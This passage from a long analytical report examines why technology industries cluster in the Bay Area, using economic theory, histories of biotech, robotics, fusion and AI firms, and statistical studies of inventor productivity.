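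The 72 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems because France's diverse areas include large cities such as Lyon, where many moves of every kind begin. The difference between industries is stronger evidence, since furniture makers were leaving the same cities and didn't follow the pattern. Pacific Fusion's choice of New Mexico for its main site looks like an American example of the pattern.

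However, the model explains San Francisco less well than it explains Lyon. Its nursery is a city with many different industries, and by that standard New York or Los Angeles should be at least as good. We also need the general inputs to explain why startups prefer the Bay Area. The model is also about production, and an AI company has no assembly line to move. The company can put its data centres somewhere cheap and keep its researchers where they are.

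### Clusters that grow by spinoffs

In all these theories, companies benefit from their neighbours. Steven Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, showed that a cluster can form without this benefit. His theory depends on spinoffs, companies whose founders previously worked for another company in the same industry.

The theory assumes that some firms are better than others, and that good firms are more likely to produce good spinoffs because the founders have learned how a good firm works. It also assumes that founders start their companies close to home, where they know people, and that location has no other effect on profits. Suppose one very good firm happens to open in a region with no others. Its best employees leave to start firms nearby, and later some of their employees do the same. If each strong firm produced one strong spinoff every ten years and they all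 survived, one firm would become 32 in fifty years, without any company moving in from outside.

The theory implies that firms in a cluster should do better than firms elsewhere only if they descend from its leading firms. If being near other firms were the cause, every firm in the cluster should do better. Klepper tested these predictions using records of American car makers from 1895 and of companies that began making computer chips between 1965 and 1987. In any given year, a car maker in the Detroit area was 32 percent less likely to leave the industry than one elsewhere, but only spinoffs had this advantage, mostly those of leading firms that had started large. Chip companies in Silicon Valley had a 28 percent lower risk of exit, but this difference disappeared once Klepper took account of which companies were spinoffs of a top-20 firm.

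The theory could not explain some results. Boston's chip companies also had a lower risk of exit, and that lower risk did not vanish. More importantly, firms in the clusters produced far more spinoffs than equally successful firms elsewhere. Silicon Valley chip companies produced them at about five times the rate of others with the same market share and age, or a little over twice the rate without Fairchild Semiconductor, the region's first great chip company. Texas Instruments, in Dallas, was as innovative as Fairchild and sold more, but only three of its spinoffs reached an industry list of the larger producers, compared with 14 of Fairchild's.

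Klepper suggested several possible reasons, including California's law on non-competes, the example of colleagues who had already left, and better local finance for startups. Local finance is a general input, so neighbours may still matter by making companies easier to start, rather than better once they exist. *Scaling Production*, a later re-examination of Detroit's rise, also found gaps in Klepper's account, which relies mainly on how long firms survived. Survival is an incomplete measure of success because a firm that stays tiny for 20 years counts for more than one that grows huge and is sold after ten.

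The two kinds of theory lead to very different decisions for an outsider. If Klepper is right about what makes clusters strong, a company that moves from Ohio to San Francisco will pay more rent without getting any better. It would do better to hire somebody from a leading firm.

### How a cluster can get stuck

Even when neighbours help, the cluster may be in the wrong place. Imagine 100 founders who can live in San Francisco or in a rival city. If n of them live in San Francisco, each founder there earns 4 + 0.1n, and each founder in the rival city earns 6 + 0.1(100 − n). An arrival raises each founder's earnings by the same amount in either city, but the rival city starts out better, perhaps because it is cheaper.

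| Founders in San Francisco | Each earns in San Francisco | Each earns in the rival city | Which way founders want to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 6.1 for the first to arrive | Nobody moves |
| 80 | 12 | 8 | To San Francisco |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 40 | 8 | 12 | To the rival city |
| 0 | 4.1 for the first to arrive | 16 | Nobody moves |

The tipping point is 60 founders in San Francisco, where earnings there (4 + 0.1n) equal earnings in the rival city (6 + 0.1(100 − n)). Above it, founders move to San Francisco until all 100 are there, each earning 14. They would each earn 16 if they all lived in the rival city, but anyone who moved there alone would earn about 6. This is lock-in, in which no founder gains by moving first even though all would gain by moving together.

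A group can break the lock-in, but its members would have to accept a temporary loss or recruit a much larger group. If 41 founders left together, the rival city would become the better place and the rest would follow. Until they did, the 41 would earn 10.1 instead of 14. A group would need at least 81 members to be better off immediately. Duranton and Puga describe the same difficulty with founding new cities, and note that property developers or local governments can solve it by organising the move. A scattered field of startups or charities seldom has anyone who can do that.

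The example also shows how the founders could have ended up in the worse city. Suppose the founders arrive one at a time and each picks whichever city pays more that day. A newcomer will choose San Francisco only if it is already more than 20 founders ahead. If an early success such as Fairchild had put 25 founders there before the others arrived, every later founder would have followed them. Arthur (1989), in *Silicon Valley Locational Clusters*, worked out a general version, in which firms with different tastes arrive in random order. Which firms come early is a matter of chance, and the gains from being together can then lock the whole industry into one region.

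Founders might also choose a city because earlier founders did, even if it is a poor location. Duranton and Puga summarise research on this kind of herding, in which each firm has some weak private information and can see what earlier firms chose. If the first two firms happen to choose badly, the third may reasonably follow them even when its own information favours a better location, because two choices seem to outweigh it. Every later firm does the same, so a cluster of a hundred companies may reflect the judgement of only the first two.

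The numbers in the table are invented and show only that lock-in is possible. We can't observe what today's AI founders would earn if they all lived in Chicago, so we can't tell from the size of the Bay Area's cluster whether the region is the best place or merely where everyone already is.

### Rents, wages and distance

Gathering also has drawbacks, which keep everyone from living in one city. Marshall noticed that the high price of central land was already pushing factories to the edges of large towns. He also warned that a district with one industry suffers badly when demand for its product falls, while in a place with several industries, the others can support one through a bad period.

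In Duranton and Puga's models, income per person rises with a city's size and then falls as commutes lengthen and land gets more expensive. In the model of shared suppliers, doubling the cost of commuting halves the ideal size of a city. People also keep moving until they are equally well off everywhere. As a result, a typical company gains roughly nothing by moving into a cluster, because even if the companies there are highly productive, rents and wages will have risen to match. A newcomer benefits if it gains more from its neighbours than the average company does.

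Wages are a particular problem for employers who can't charge more for what they produce. In the matching model, each worker is paid μ/n less than they produce, so the gap shrinks as the number of firms, n, increases. This is good for staff but bad for an employer on a fixed budget. An AI safety charity in San Francisco can choose from more suitable engineers than it could in most cities, but it competes for them with AI companies that can offer far more money.

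Better communication and transport could weaken or strengthen clusters. Marshall thought the railway, the printing press and the telegraph were already making life easier for isolated businesses. He saw that cheaper travel also let skilled people take their trade elsewhere, but that cheaper transport of goods concentrated industries by letting one town supply the world. Remote work probably has both effects. An engineer can now work for a San Francisco company from Denver, and the company can serve customers in Denver without opening an office there.

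Knowledge can also travel inside companies. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* reports that 80.7 percent of American inventors work for firms that also have inventors in other technology clusters. A company with a small team in the Bay Area can pick up ideas there and pass them to its other offices by email or video call. This may justify an outpost, but it is a much weaker argument for moving the whole organisation.

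### What theory cannot settle

Sharing, matching and learning all produce large cities with high wages and high rents, so their effects are very hard to separate in data. Duranton and Puga call this "Marshallian" equivalence. The difference still matters to an organisation deciding what to do. To get the benefits of matching, it has to recruit in the cluster, but to learn from its neighbours it has to spend time with them, which renting an office in San Francisco doesn't guarantee.

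Learning is the gain people most often have in mind when they recommend the Bay Area, but it is the one economists understand least. In the model of young workers above, Duranton and Puga assume that a city with more skilled people is a better place to learn, though they acknowledge that crowding might instead reduce the number and quality of meetings. In *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies*, Puga (2009) still found that economists had good models of sharing and matching but no deep understanding of learning in cities.

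The theory is weaker still on short distances. Some models assume that ideas spread less easily over longer distances within a city, but economists chose the rate of decline with little explanation. Depending on that rate, the same model can produce a city with one dense centre, several smaller centres or none. Most of what economists know concerns whole cities and regions, so these models can give a reason to choose the Bay Area over Ohio, but not San Francisco over Berkeley.

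## How each field came to the Bay Area, or did not

Histories can narrow down the economic explanations for a cluster, because they show who started the companies, what they needed and where they got it. Biotechnology, robotics, fusion and AI all came to a region that already had a large electronics industry, so this section begins with how that region came to differ from Boston, which started with many of the same advantages.

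### Silicon Valley and Route 128

From the 1940s the federal government spent heavily on science and defence in both California and Massachusetts, and venture capital followed, as Ho (2022) describes in *Commercializing Science*. Many of Silicon Valley's early chip, computer and aerospace operations belonged to companies from other regions that wanted to be near Stanford. By about 1965 the area had enough engineers to support investors, lawyers and recruiters who specialised in young companies. Boston's technology companies grew up along Route 128, the highway around the city.

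The biggest companies on Route 128 made minicomputers, which were cheaper than mainframes and small enough for a single department. In the 1980s customers turned to workstations and personal computers. Digital Equipment, Wang, Prime and Data General all declined steeply, while Silicon Valley kept producing new companies. AnnaLee Saxenian, a professor at Berkeley, offered an explanation in her 1994 book *Regional Advantage*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Cultural Difference With Bottom-Line Effects*, she credited Silicon Valley's open, entrepreneurial business culture, in which companies also collaborated.

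In Saxenian's account, Silicon Valley engineers changed jobs often and swapped advice with friends at rival companies, and their employers bought parts from specialised suppliers nearby. Route 128 companies guarded their technology and made most of what they needed themselves. In *Inside-Out*, Saxenian (1996) used the comparison to criticise economists who explain a cluster's success by the gains from being close together. Both regions were clusters, so closeness alone can't explain why only Silicon Valley adapted.

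Apollo Computer, near Boston, had the first commercial success with workstations in the early 1980s and ran them on its own operating system. Sun Microsystems started in Silicon Valley in 1982 and used standard parts from outside suppliers. Sun overtook Apollo within about five years, and Hewlett-Packard bought Apollo in 1989.

Kenney and von Burg (1999), in *Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence*, thought this put too much weight on culture and organisation. They attributed the difference mainly to what each region made. Chips went into a growing range of products, so people who left chip companies could start businesses in many new markets, while minicomputers opened up fewer. They also distinguished a region's established companies from the organisations that help start new ones. *The Coevolution of Technologies and Institutions* (2018) makes the related argument that culture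 is as much a result of a region's industry as a cause of it. On this view, people in Silicon Valley learned their habits from earlier startups and inherited little from the Gold Rush.

Technology can't explain everything either. Klepper found that chip makers in Silicon Valley produced far more spinoffs than equally successful chip makers elsewhere. But Silicon Valley and Boston differed in their laws, customers, habits and products, and with only two regions to compare, nobody can measure how much each difference contributed. Boston also later matched the Bay Area in biotechnology, which weakens the case that its culture held it back.

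### Biotechnology

In November 1972 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), talked at a conference in Hawaii. Boyer's laboratory had an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to other DNA cut in the same way. Cohen worked on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide. By combining these tools, they could splice a gene into a plasmid, producing recombinant DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium that would copy it.

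*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Cohen later traced the invention to that conversation. The two scientists worked about 35 miles apart, but they had the idea at a meeting more than 2,000 miles away. Living in the same region probably helped them more afterwards, when they needed to exchange materials. In 1973 John Morrow, a Stanford student, helped them put frog DNA into bacteria. The bacteria copied the DNA and began to read it, which suggested that they could one day make human proteins such as insulin.

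Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing office, read about the frog experiment in the *New York Times* and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Stanford filed the application in November 1974 and later licensed the method non-exclusively, so any company could pay to use it, and hundreds eventually did. This policy helped the whole industry but gave the Bay Area no special advantage, since a company in Boston or Switzerland could buy the same licence.

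Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech in April 1976. Kleiner Perkins, a Silicon Valley venture firm where Swanson had worked, invested $100,000 that year, which paid for research in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF. Ho thinks that without Kleiner Perkins the company might never have afforded its first experiments. Genentech later trained the managers and scientists of many other companies. Tularik (1991) and Denali (2015), for example, both had founders from Genentech and opened in South San Francisco, where Genentech is. Klepper's theory describes this process, in which one very good company seeds a cluster.

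Ho also partly credits Stanford's friendliness towards business, and contrasts it with UCSF, where the biologist J. Michael Bishop, later the chancellor, distrusted commercial work. But individual scientists did not always match their university's reputation. Boyer, who started the company, was at UCSF. Cohen, at Stanford, only advised a different company, Cetus, and the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had reservations about patenting academic work at all.

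### The Asilomar conference

While Cohen and Boyer were developing the technique, other scientists worried that it was dangerous. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of Berg's, took a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, near New York, where she described a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, her instructor, telephoned Berg to object. Berg saw no real danger at first, but after talking to other scientists he postponed the experiment.

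Cohen and Boyer's results made the question more urgent. At a conference in New Hampshire in 1973, scientists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the work. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Berg's committee called on scientists everywhere in July 1974 to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. Cohen and Boyer signed the committee's letter, and four months later Stanford applied for their patent.

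Berg then invited about 150 molecular biologists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, to meet in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the coast about two hours' drive south of San Francisco. The organisers admitted 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The organisers kept the discussion to laboratory hazards, and David Baltimore of MIT opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of the technique. They had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology and who would benefit, but decided against it.

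The participants agreed to resume the research, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based largely on their conclusions. The guidelines sorted laboratories into four levels of physical containment, from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, and required weakened organisms for some work. They applied to scientists with federal grants but not to private companies.

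The rules changed who won the first commercial race, which was to make human insulin in bacteria. Natural human DNA might carry unknown viruses, so cloning it required a P4 laboratory. Boyer didn't want to work in one, so Genentech hired chemists at City of Hope, a hospital in Southern California, to build the insulin gene from scratch, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. In September 1978 Genentech and City of Hope produced insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract. A rival UCSF group had used a plasmid before NIH certified it and eventually destroyed the clones. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, another competitor, took his experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

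Yi argues that without Asilomar someone else might have won. If so, the safety guidelines helped the Bay Area's leading company, but only because Boyer found a way around them that also avoided the hazard. There is no sign that the region's industry as a whole suffered. NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978.

### The Cambridge hearings and Boston's rise

The argument in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began when Harvard wanted to convert space for a P3 laboratory and some of its own biologists objected. They had allies in Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists whose MIT chapter had surveyed 150 laboratory technicians, students and others about safety at work. Worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch Harvard's internal review, and in June 1976 a local newspaper put the dispute on its cover. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how this turned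 a question of research policy into one of public health, over which Massachusetts cities have broad powers.

Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, called hearings for 23 June and 7 July. At the second, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on certain experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported at the time. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

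The Cambridge City Council also handed the question to a board of residents that included clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board questioned scientists for months and in January 1977 recommended letting the research go ahead. The council then banned P4 work and required laboratories to write safety manuals and train their staff. It also made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including privately funded laboratories, which the federal rules had left out.

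The rules did hinder local scientists at first. Until Harvard finished its laboratory, its biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT, in New York or farther away. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that Cambridge had forbidden experiments that NIH allowed. In 1979, this still looked like a case of local politics driving research out of town.

In January 1980 Biogen, which Gilbert and other scientists had founded in Geneva, was choosing a site for an American laboratory. One investor warned against Cambridge because of its biohazard committee, but Biogen's American scientists insisted on being near MIT or Harvard. Managers found no suitable building in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden were uneasy about the work. According to an internal document that Scheffler found, the company reasoned that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while the surrounding communities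 were uncertain.

Biogen helped bring the rules back. Its letter to the city led officials to discover that they had accidentally repealed the 1977 ordinance a year after passing it. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused to reapply for permission every year because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building. The council passed a new ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

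Genetics Institute, a company founded by the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne, first tried cities without rules. In Somerville, about 200 people came to a meeting, and the city refused a permit and considered a complete ban. In Boston, hundreds turned out in a neighbourhood already fighting the local hospitals over a power station. The company opened a laboratory there, but moved to Cambridge in 1982. Its chief executive recalled Vellucci saying privately that he wanted the jobs and taxes but would attack the company at the public hearing: "I'm going to roast you".

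Banks also preferred clear rules. Venture capitalists would pay for scientists but not for laboratories, so companies had to borrow, and lenders worried that neighbours might stop construction halfway through. Lenders began asking the Cambridge committee to confirm that a company had its approvals. By the 1990s the industry's trade association was urging other towns to copy the Cambridge ordinance, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had similar rules.

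Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance anchored the industry in Cambridge. People who took part give a similar explanation. In *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (GBH News, 2026), Biogen co-founder Phillip Sharp and David Clem, a councillor who later developed laboratory buildings, say companies came because the rules were settled. Both profited from the industry, and their explanation flatters the city. Jonathan King of MIT, who testified against the scientists' assurances in 1976, told GBH that he would have liked stronger rules but that they were a step forward for public health and plainly hadn't stopped his colleagues from getting rich.

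The evidence suggests that early, strict and predictable safety rules were compatible with rapid growth, but it does not show that the ordinance caused the cluster. Biogen's own papers put nearness to MIT and Harvard first. The rules mattered when the company compared Cambridge with towns a few miles away, where much of the uncertainty came from the same controversy. California companies avoided local controversy or regulation and still prospered. Genentech's lawyer recalled choosing South San Francisco partly because people were marching against cloning in Berkeley, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville to avoid rules it expected in Berkeley. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) notes that this kind of avoidance was more common in California.

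Boston's rise took many years after the ordinance. Ho reports that in 2003 it still trailed the Bay Area in life-science jobs, wage growth and patents. Massachusetts then offered tax credits, and large drug companies moved research there. Bristol Myers Squibb received $67 million in tax breaks and other incentives and built a $750 million site. Novartis, which reportedly turned down state help, spent $250 million to move its research headquarters to Cambridge. Novartis's decision suggests that scientists were the main attraction and subsidies a smaller one.

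The Bay Area and Boston both had strong universities and hospitals, and a first generation of companies whose staff went on to start others. The Bay Area also had venture capitalists willing to back a company with no product, which is probably the main reason for its early lead. But Genentech was one company, and Boyer might have met a different investor, so we can't know whether the Bay Area would have led at all if Swanson had lived in Boston.

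The two safety episodes are also evidence about where people worried about a technology need to be. The warning that led to Asilomar came by telephone from the other side of the country, after a student had described her work at a summer course. The people who organised the response belonged to the same profession and met at conferences. In Cambridge, the critics worked in the laboratories or lived near them, and they could go to a council with power over the buildings. This gave outsiders a voice in the decision, which Asilomar had not done. But living nearby was not enough to keep the critics influential. Scheffler found that by the time Cambridge decided how to host the industry, the activist groups had moved on to global issues and were largely absent from the debates.

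### Robotics

Robotics started on the East Coast. General Motors began using the first industrial robot, an arm from the Connecticut company Unimation, at a New Jersey factory in 1961. The Bay Area's early contribution was robots that could sense and plan. Between 1966 and 1972 the Stanford Research Institute, now SRI International, used Defense Department money to build Shakey, a wheeled machine that planned its own route around rooms full of blocks. At Stanford, Victor Scheinman designed a computer-controlled electric arm and started a company to sell similar arms. In 1977 he sold the business to Unimation, which developed the design into one of the best-known factory robots.

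Over the following decades, researchers moved among a few universities. Hans Moravec, who had programmed a cart at Stanford to steer itself around obstacles, left in 1980 for Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, which had opened its Robotics Institute a year earlier. Marc Raibert began building legged robots at Carnegie Mellon, took the work to MIT and left in 1992 to start Boston Dynamics. Rodney Brooks earned a doctorate at Stanford, then taught at MIT and co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot near Boston. These moves make it hard to credit any one place with the field's ideas.

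Self-driving cars are the clearest comparison, since Stanford and Pittsburgh's Carnegie Mellon raced against each other. In 2005 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $2 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 132 miles of desert. Stanford won, and Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles came second and third. Stanford's team was led by Sebastian Thrun, who had left Carnegie Mellon two years before. In 2007 Carnegie Mellon won a contest on simulated city streets and Stanford came second. Judging by these results, Pittsburgh was at least as good at the technology as the Bay Area.

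But Google was in the Bay Area, and in 2009 it started a self-driving project under Thrun. The project, which later became Waymo, hired people from both teams, including Chris Urmson, who had led the technical work on Carnegie Mellon's winning car. Google's search advertising was so profitable that it could pay for more than a decade of research without revenue, which no company in Pittsburgh could do. Uber hired dozens of Carnegie Mellon's researchers in 2015 for a laboratory in Pittsburgh, then sold the unit five years later. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, another Pittsburgh developer, in 2022. Urmson later co-founded Aurora, the Pittsburgh self-driving truck company.

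Another rich backer, Scott Hassan, who had written code for Google's first search engine, largely funded Willow Garage, a laboratory that opened in Menlo Park in 2006. Its engineers continued a Stanford project to build a general-purpose household robot and developed the Robot Operating System, free software that helps the parts of a robot work together. Willow Garage never found a profitable business and had shut down by 2014, but its former staff started several companies, including Fetch Robotics, which made warehouse robots. Researchers all over the world use the Robot Operating System, so its benefits did not stay in the Bay Area.

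The newest robotics companies train neural networks to control robots instead of programming each movement. Physical Intelligence, which opened in San Francisco in 2024, has founders from Berkeley, Stanford and Google. Skild AI, founded by two Carnegie Mellon professors, has similar aims but is based in Pittsburgh. Its investors include Lightspeed, a Silicon Valley venture firm. As robotics comes to depend more on machine learning, its companies need more of the same people as AI companies. That should draw them to the Bay Area, though Skild's location suggests that a company can still choose to be elsewhere.

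The Bay Area stood out for its long-term funding. All three regions had excellent laboratories and defence grants, but only the Bay Area had Google's profits and people who had grown rich from Google. Robotics there benefited from the earlier success of a search engine. We can't tell from this whether the region is a better place to build robots, because nobody has given Pittsburgh the same amount of money for the same length of time.

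### Fusion

The Bay Area has had fusion scientists for as long as it has had chip companies. The government opened a nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, and its physicists later worked on using lasers to crush tiny capsules of hydrogen until the atoms fuse. Their biggest machine, the National Ignition Facility, has 192 laser beams and mainly helps the government maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions. On 5 December 2022, one shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, the first time a laboratory had got more energy out of fusion fuel than it delivered to the fuel. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power plant would need far more efficient lasers.

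Several companies have grown out of this work. Annie Kritcher, the physicist who led the design of the 2022 experiment, co-founded Inertia Enterprises with Jeff Lawson, who had founded the software company Twilio. A cluster should produce partnerships like this one, between a weapons physicist and a San Francisco software founder. But Xcimer Energy, another laser-fusion company, moved from Silicon Valley to Denver in 2024. Pacific Fusion, whose team includes former Livermore scientists, had a technical reason to choose Albuquerque, because it plans to use huge pulses of electric current, as Sandia National Laboratories does with a machine there. State officials also offered incentives.

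Commonwealth Fusion Systems came from MIT. For more than 20 years researchers there ran a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot fuel in place with magnets. The government stopped funding it in 2016. The group had been working out how a new kind of superconducting tape could make the magnets stronger and the machine smaller, and in 2018 several members left to build the smaller machine. Their early funding included $50 million from Eni, an Italian oil company. They put their factory and test reactor in Devens, a former army base about 40 miles from the university, so they could keep working with MIT without paying Cambridge rents.

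Helion's founders had worked on fusion and space propulsion around Seattle, some of them at the University of Washington. In 2014 they joined Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley programme that gives startups money and a few months of advice. They got to know Sam Altman there, who ran the programme and became their biggest backer. Then they went back to Washington state. Zap Energy, another company that came out of the university's research, also stayed nearby. Companies building large, precise metal equipment in Seattle can use the machinists and suppliers who serve Boeing.

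The planned power plants are even further from San Francisco. Commonwealth intends to build its first, of about 400 megawatts, in Chesterfield County, Virginia, on land owned by the utility Dominion Energy. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and Google has agreed to buy half the plant's power. In 2025 Helion began work on a smaller plant to supply Microsoft at Malaga, in central Washington, close to hydroelectric dams and their transmission lines. Type One Energy, a Tennessee company, is working with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, to build a plant at a retired coal station. Each developer wanted a grid connection, a willing utility and a customer, and the Bay Area's density of engineers would not have helped with any of these.

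The decisive input in fusion has been a team that already knew how to build one particular kind of machine. These teams formed around government-funded equipment, and most stayed close to it. This looks like good evidence that special inputs can outweigh the Bay Area's general ones. But Commonwealth and Helion both started before Livermore's success in 2022, so the region's laser companies have had less time, and a working reactor could still make Livermore the centre of the field. Where companies decide to build plants is little evidence of where the researchers will end up, since plants need land and power lines.

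### AI

Many of the ideas behind today's AI came from outside the Bay Area. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto built the image-recognition system that convinced companies in 2012 that neural networks were worth buying. DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google bought Hinton's small company in 2013 and DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind stayed in London, but others moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. By 2015 Google employed a large share of the world's leading AI researchers.

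OpenAI began partly as a response to this. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. They recruited Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, from Google. Other early researchers had trained at Berkeley and Stanford. The first staff met in the San Francisco apartment of Greg Brockman, who had been chief technology officer of Stripe, then based in the same city. OpenAI started in San Francisco instead of Mountain View largely because its founders lived in the city.

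Anthropic, now one of the cluster's largest companies, followed the pattern that Klepper described. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues after disagreements about OpenAI's direction, including its approach to safety. They stayed in San Francisco. Former OpenAI staff also founded Perplexity, an AI search company, and Thinking Machines Lab, both in San Francisco, and Safe Superintelligence, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Much of the cluster grew out of OpenAI and Google.

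This happened while people were predicting the end of San Francisco as a technology centre. In 2020 and 2021, Oracle and Tesla moved their headquarters from the Bay Area to Austin, and Palantir, a data company, moved to Denver. The city had about 874,000 residents in the April 2020 census and lost about 60,000 of them over the next two years. Weber (2026), in *San Francisco Is Making an AI-Powered Comeback*, writes that the pandemic abruptly destroyed a vibrant downtown economy. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors and founders began to come back.

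One explanation is that people forgot about the universities. *San Francisco Strikes Back*, a 2024 essay in Arena Magazine by the Stanford graduate Matt Wolff, argues that a network of founders can move to Miami but Stanford and Berkeley can't. Wolff adds that cryptocurrency, the fashionable technology of 2021, misled people about how the next one would work because its developers were unusually scattered. AI companies needed researchers from the universities and from Google and Meta, and most of those researchers were still in the Bay Area. The point about researchers is much stronger than the rest of the essay. Wolff clearly loves the area and presents even its cold summers and bad government as advantages, which suggests he would have found a reason for its success whatever happened.

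The exodus was also a rough test of lock-in. Many founders left at about the same time, as they would have to for an industry to move to another city. But they scattered to Miami, Austin, Denver, New York and elsewhere, so no city gained enough to replace what they had left. If they had all chosen Austin, the outcome might have been different. The return is still incomplete. San Francisco's population in January 2026 was almost 30,000 below the 2020 census, although its AI companies were worth more than ever.

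The two most important inputs were money and a small number of researchers with rare experience. Most of the researchers already worked for Google in the region or could be hired from nearby universities, but a lot of the money came from elsewhere. Microsoft, near Seattle, invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and far more later, and OpenAI trained some of its models in Microsoft's data centres in Iowa.

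A few people's decisions had a very large effect on where AI companies are now, so it is hard to draw lessons from their locations. DeepMind and DeepSeek show that frontier companies could grow in London and Hangzhou. If DeepMind had released the first popular chatbot and its staff had left to start rivals, historians would now be explaining London's lead by its universities and investors, and that explanation would sound as convincing as the ones now given for the Bay Area.

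## Statistical studies of cities, investors and job changes

Economists have records of hundreds of thousands of inventors and startups in many cities, so they can check whether the same person or company does better after moving to a bigger cluster. They have had mixed success in separating the effect of a place from the talent of its residents.

### Inventors who move to bigger clusters

The best-known estimate is by the Berkeley economist Enrico Moretti. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) uses American patents filed between 1971 and 2007, which give each inventor's home address. It follows the most prolific tenth of inventors, 109,846 people, across 179 urban regions and five broad research fields. Each field in each region counts as a cluster, and the cluster's size is its share of the country's inventors in that field.

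If an inventor who earns three patents a year anywhere lives in San Francisco, and one who earns one a year anywhere lives in Tulsa, San Francisco will look three times as productive without having helped either of them. Moretti therefore compared each inventor with the same inventor in other years. If the better inventor moves from Tulsa to San Francisco and starts earning 3.3 patents a year, the extra 0.3 can't come from her talent, which didn't change. Moretti also controlled for differences between employers, and for anything that affected all of a region's fields in the same year, such as a new airport. The estimates therefore rely on inventors who changed clusters and on clusters that grew or shrank while their inventors stayed.

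Moretti's elasticity of patents with respect to cluster size is 0.0676, so inventors in a cluster 10 percent larger produce about 0.7 percent more patents each. Moving multiplies an inventor's expected output by the ratio of the two clusters' sizes raised to the power 0.0676. In 2007 the Bay Area had 26.1 percent of American computer science inventors and Boston had 4.7 percent, a ratio of 5.6. Since 5.6^0.0676 is about 1.12, a computer scientist who moved from Boston to the Bay Area would produce about 12 percent more patents. Moretti's inventors averaged 1.08 patents a year, so this is one extra patent every seven or eight years.

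The predicted gain is much larger for someone leaving a tiny cluster. The Bay Area's computer science cluster was 867 times the size of the median one, in Gainesville, Florida, which implies 58 percent more patents for an inventor who moves between them. But few people make that move, and the formula assumes that doubling a cluster has the same effect whether it has ten inventors or ten thousand.

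Moretti treats the Bay Area as one cluster that runs from Santa Rosa, north of San Francisco, to San Jose. The formula therefore predicts no gain for an inventor who moves from Berkeley to San Francisco.

A single company usually does little to raise the productivity of others in a big cluster. Moretti estimated that Microsoft made other companies' computer scientists in Seattle 8 percent more productive, because it employed so many of the local inventors, while Cisco added only 0.2 percent in the Bay Area.

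Moretti then estimated what would happen if each field's inventors were spread evenly across the country. Computer scientists who lived in the Bay Area would become about 23 percent less productive, and those in Memphis about 23 percent more productive. Since far more inventors live in big clusters than in small ones, the losses would outweigh the gains, and the United States would produce about 11 percent fewer patents. If this is right, clusters benefit the whole country as well as the places that have them.

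### Kodak's decline in Rochester

Moretti also studied a cluster that changed size for reasons unrelated to its own inventors. Kodak, the camera-film company, employed about half the inventors in Rochester, New York, when its share price peaked in 1996. Digital photography then destroyed the market for film. The number of Kodak inventors in Rochester fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007, and the city's whole cluster shrank by about half.

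If large clusters make people more productive, Kodak's decline should also have made inventors at Rochester's other companies less productive. Moretti left out everyone at Kodak and everyone who worked on photography, because the collapse of film hurt them directly. Among the remaining inventors, those who had lived in Rochester in 1996 became 20.6 percent less productive by 2007 relative to inventors elsewhere. With more controls, the estimates ranged from 22 to 31 percent. Moretti followed the same people over time, so the departure of Rochester's best inventors can't explain the drop.

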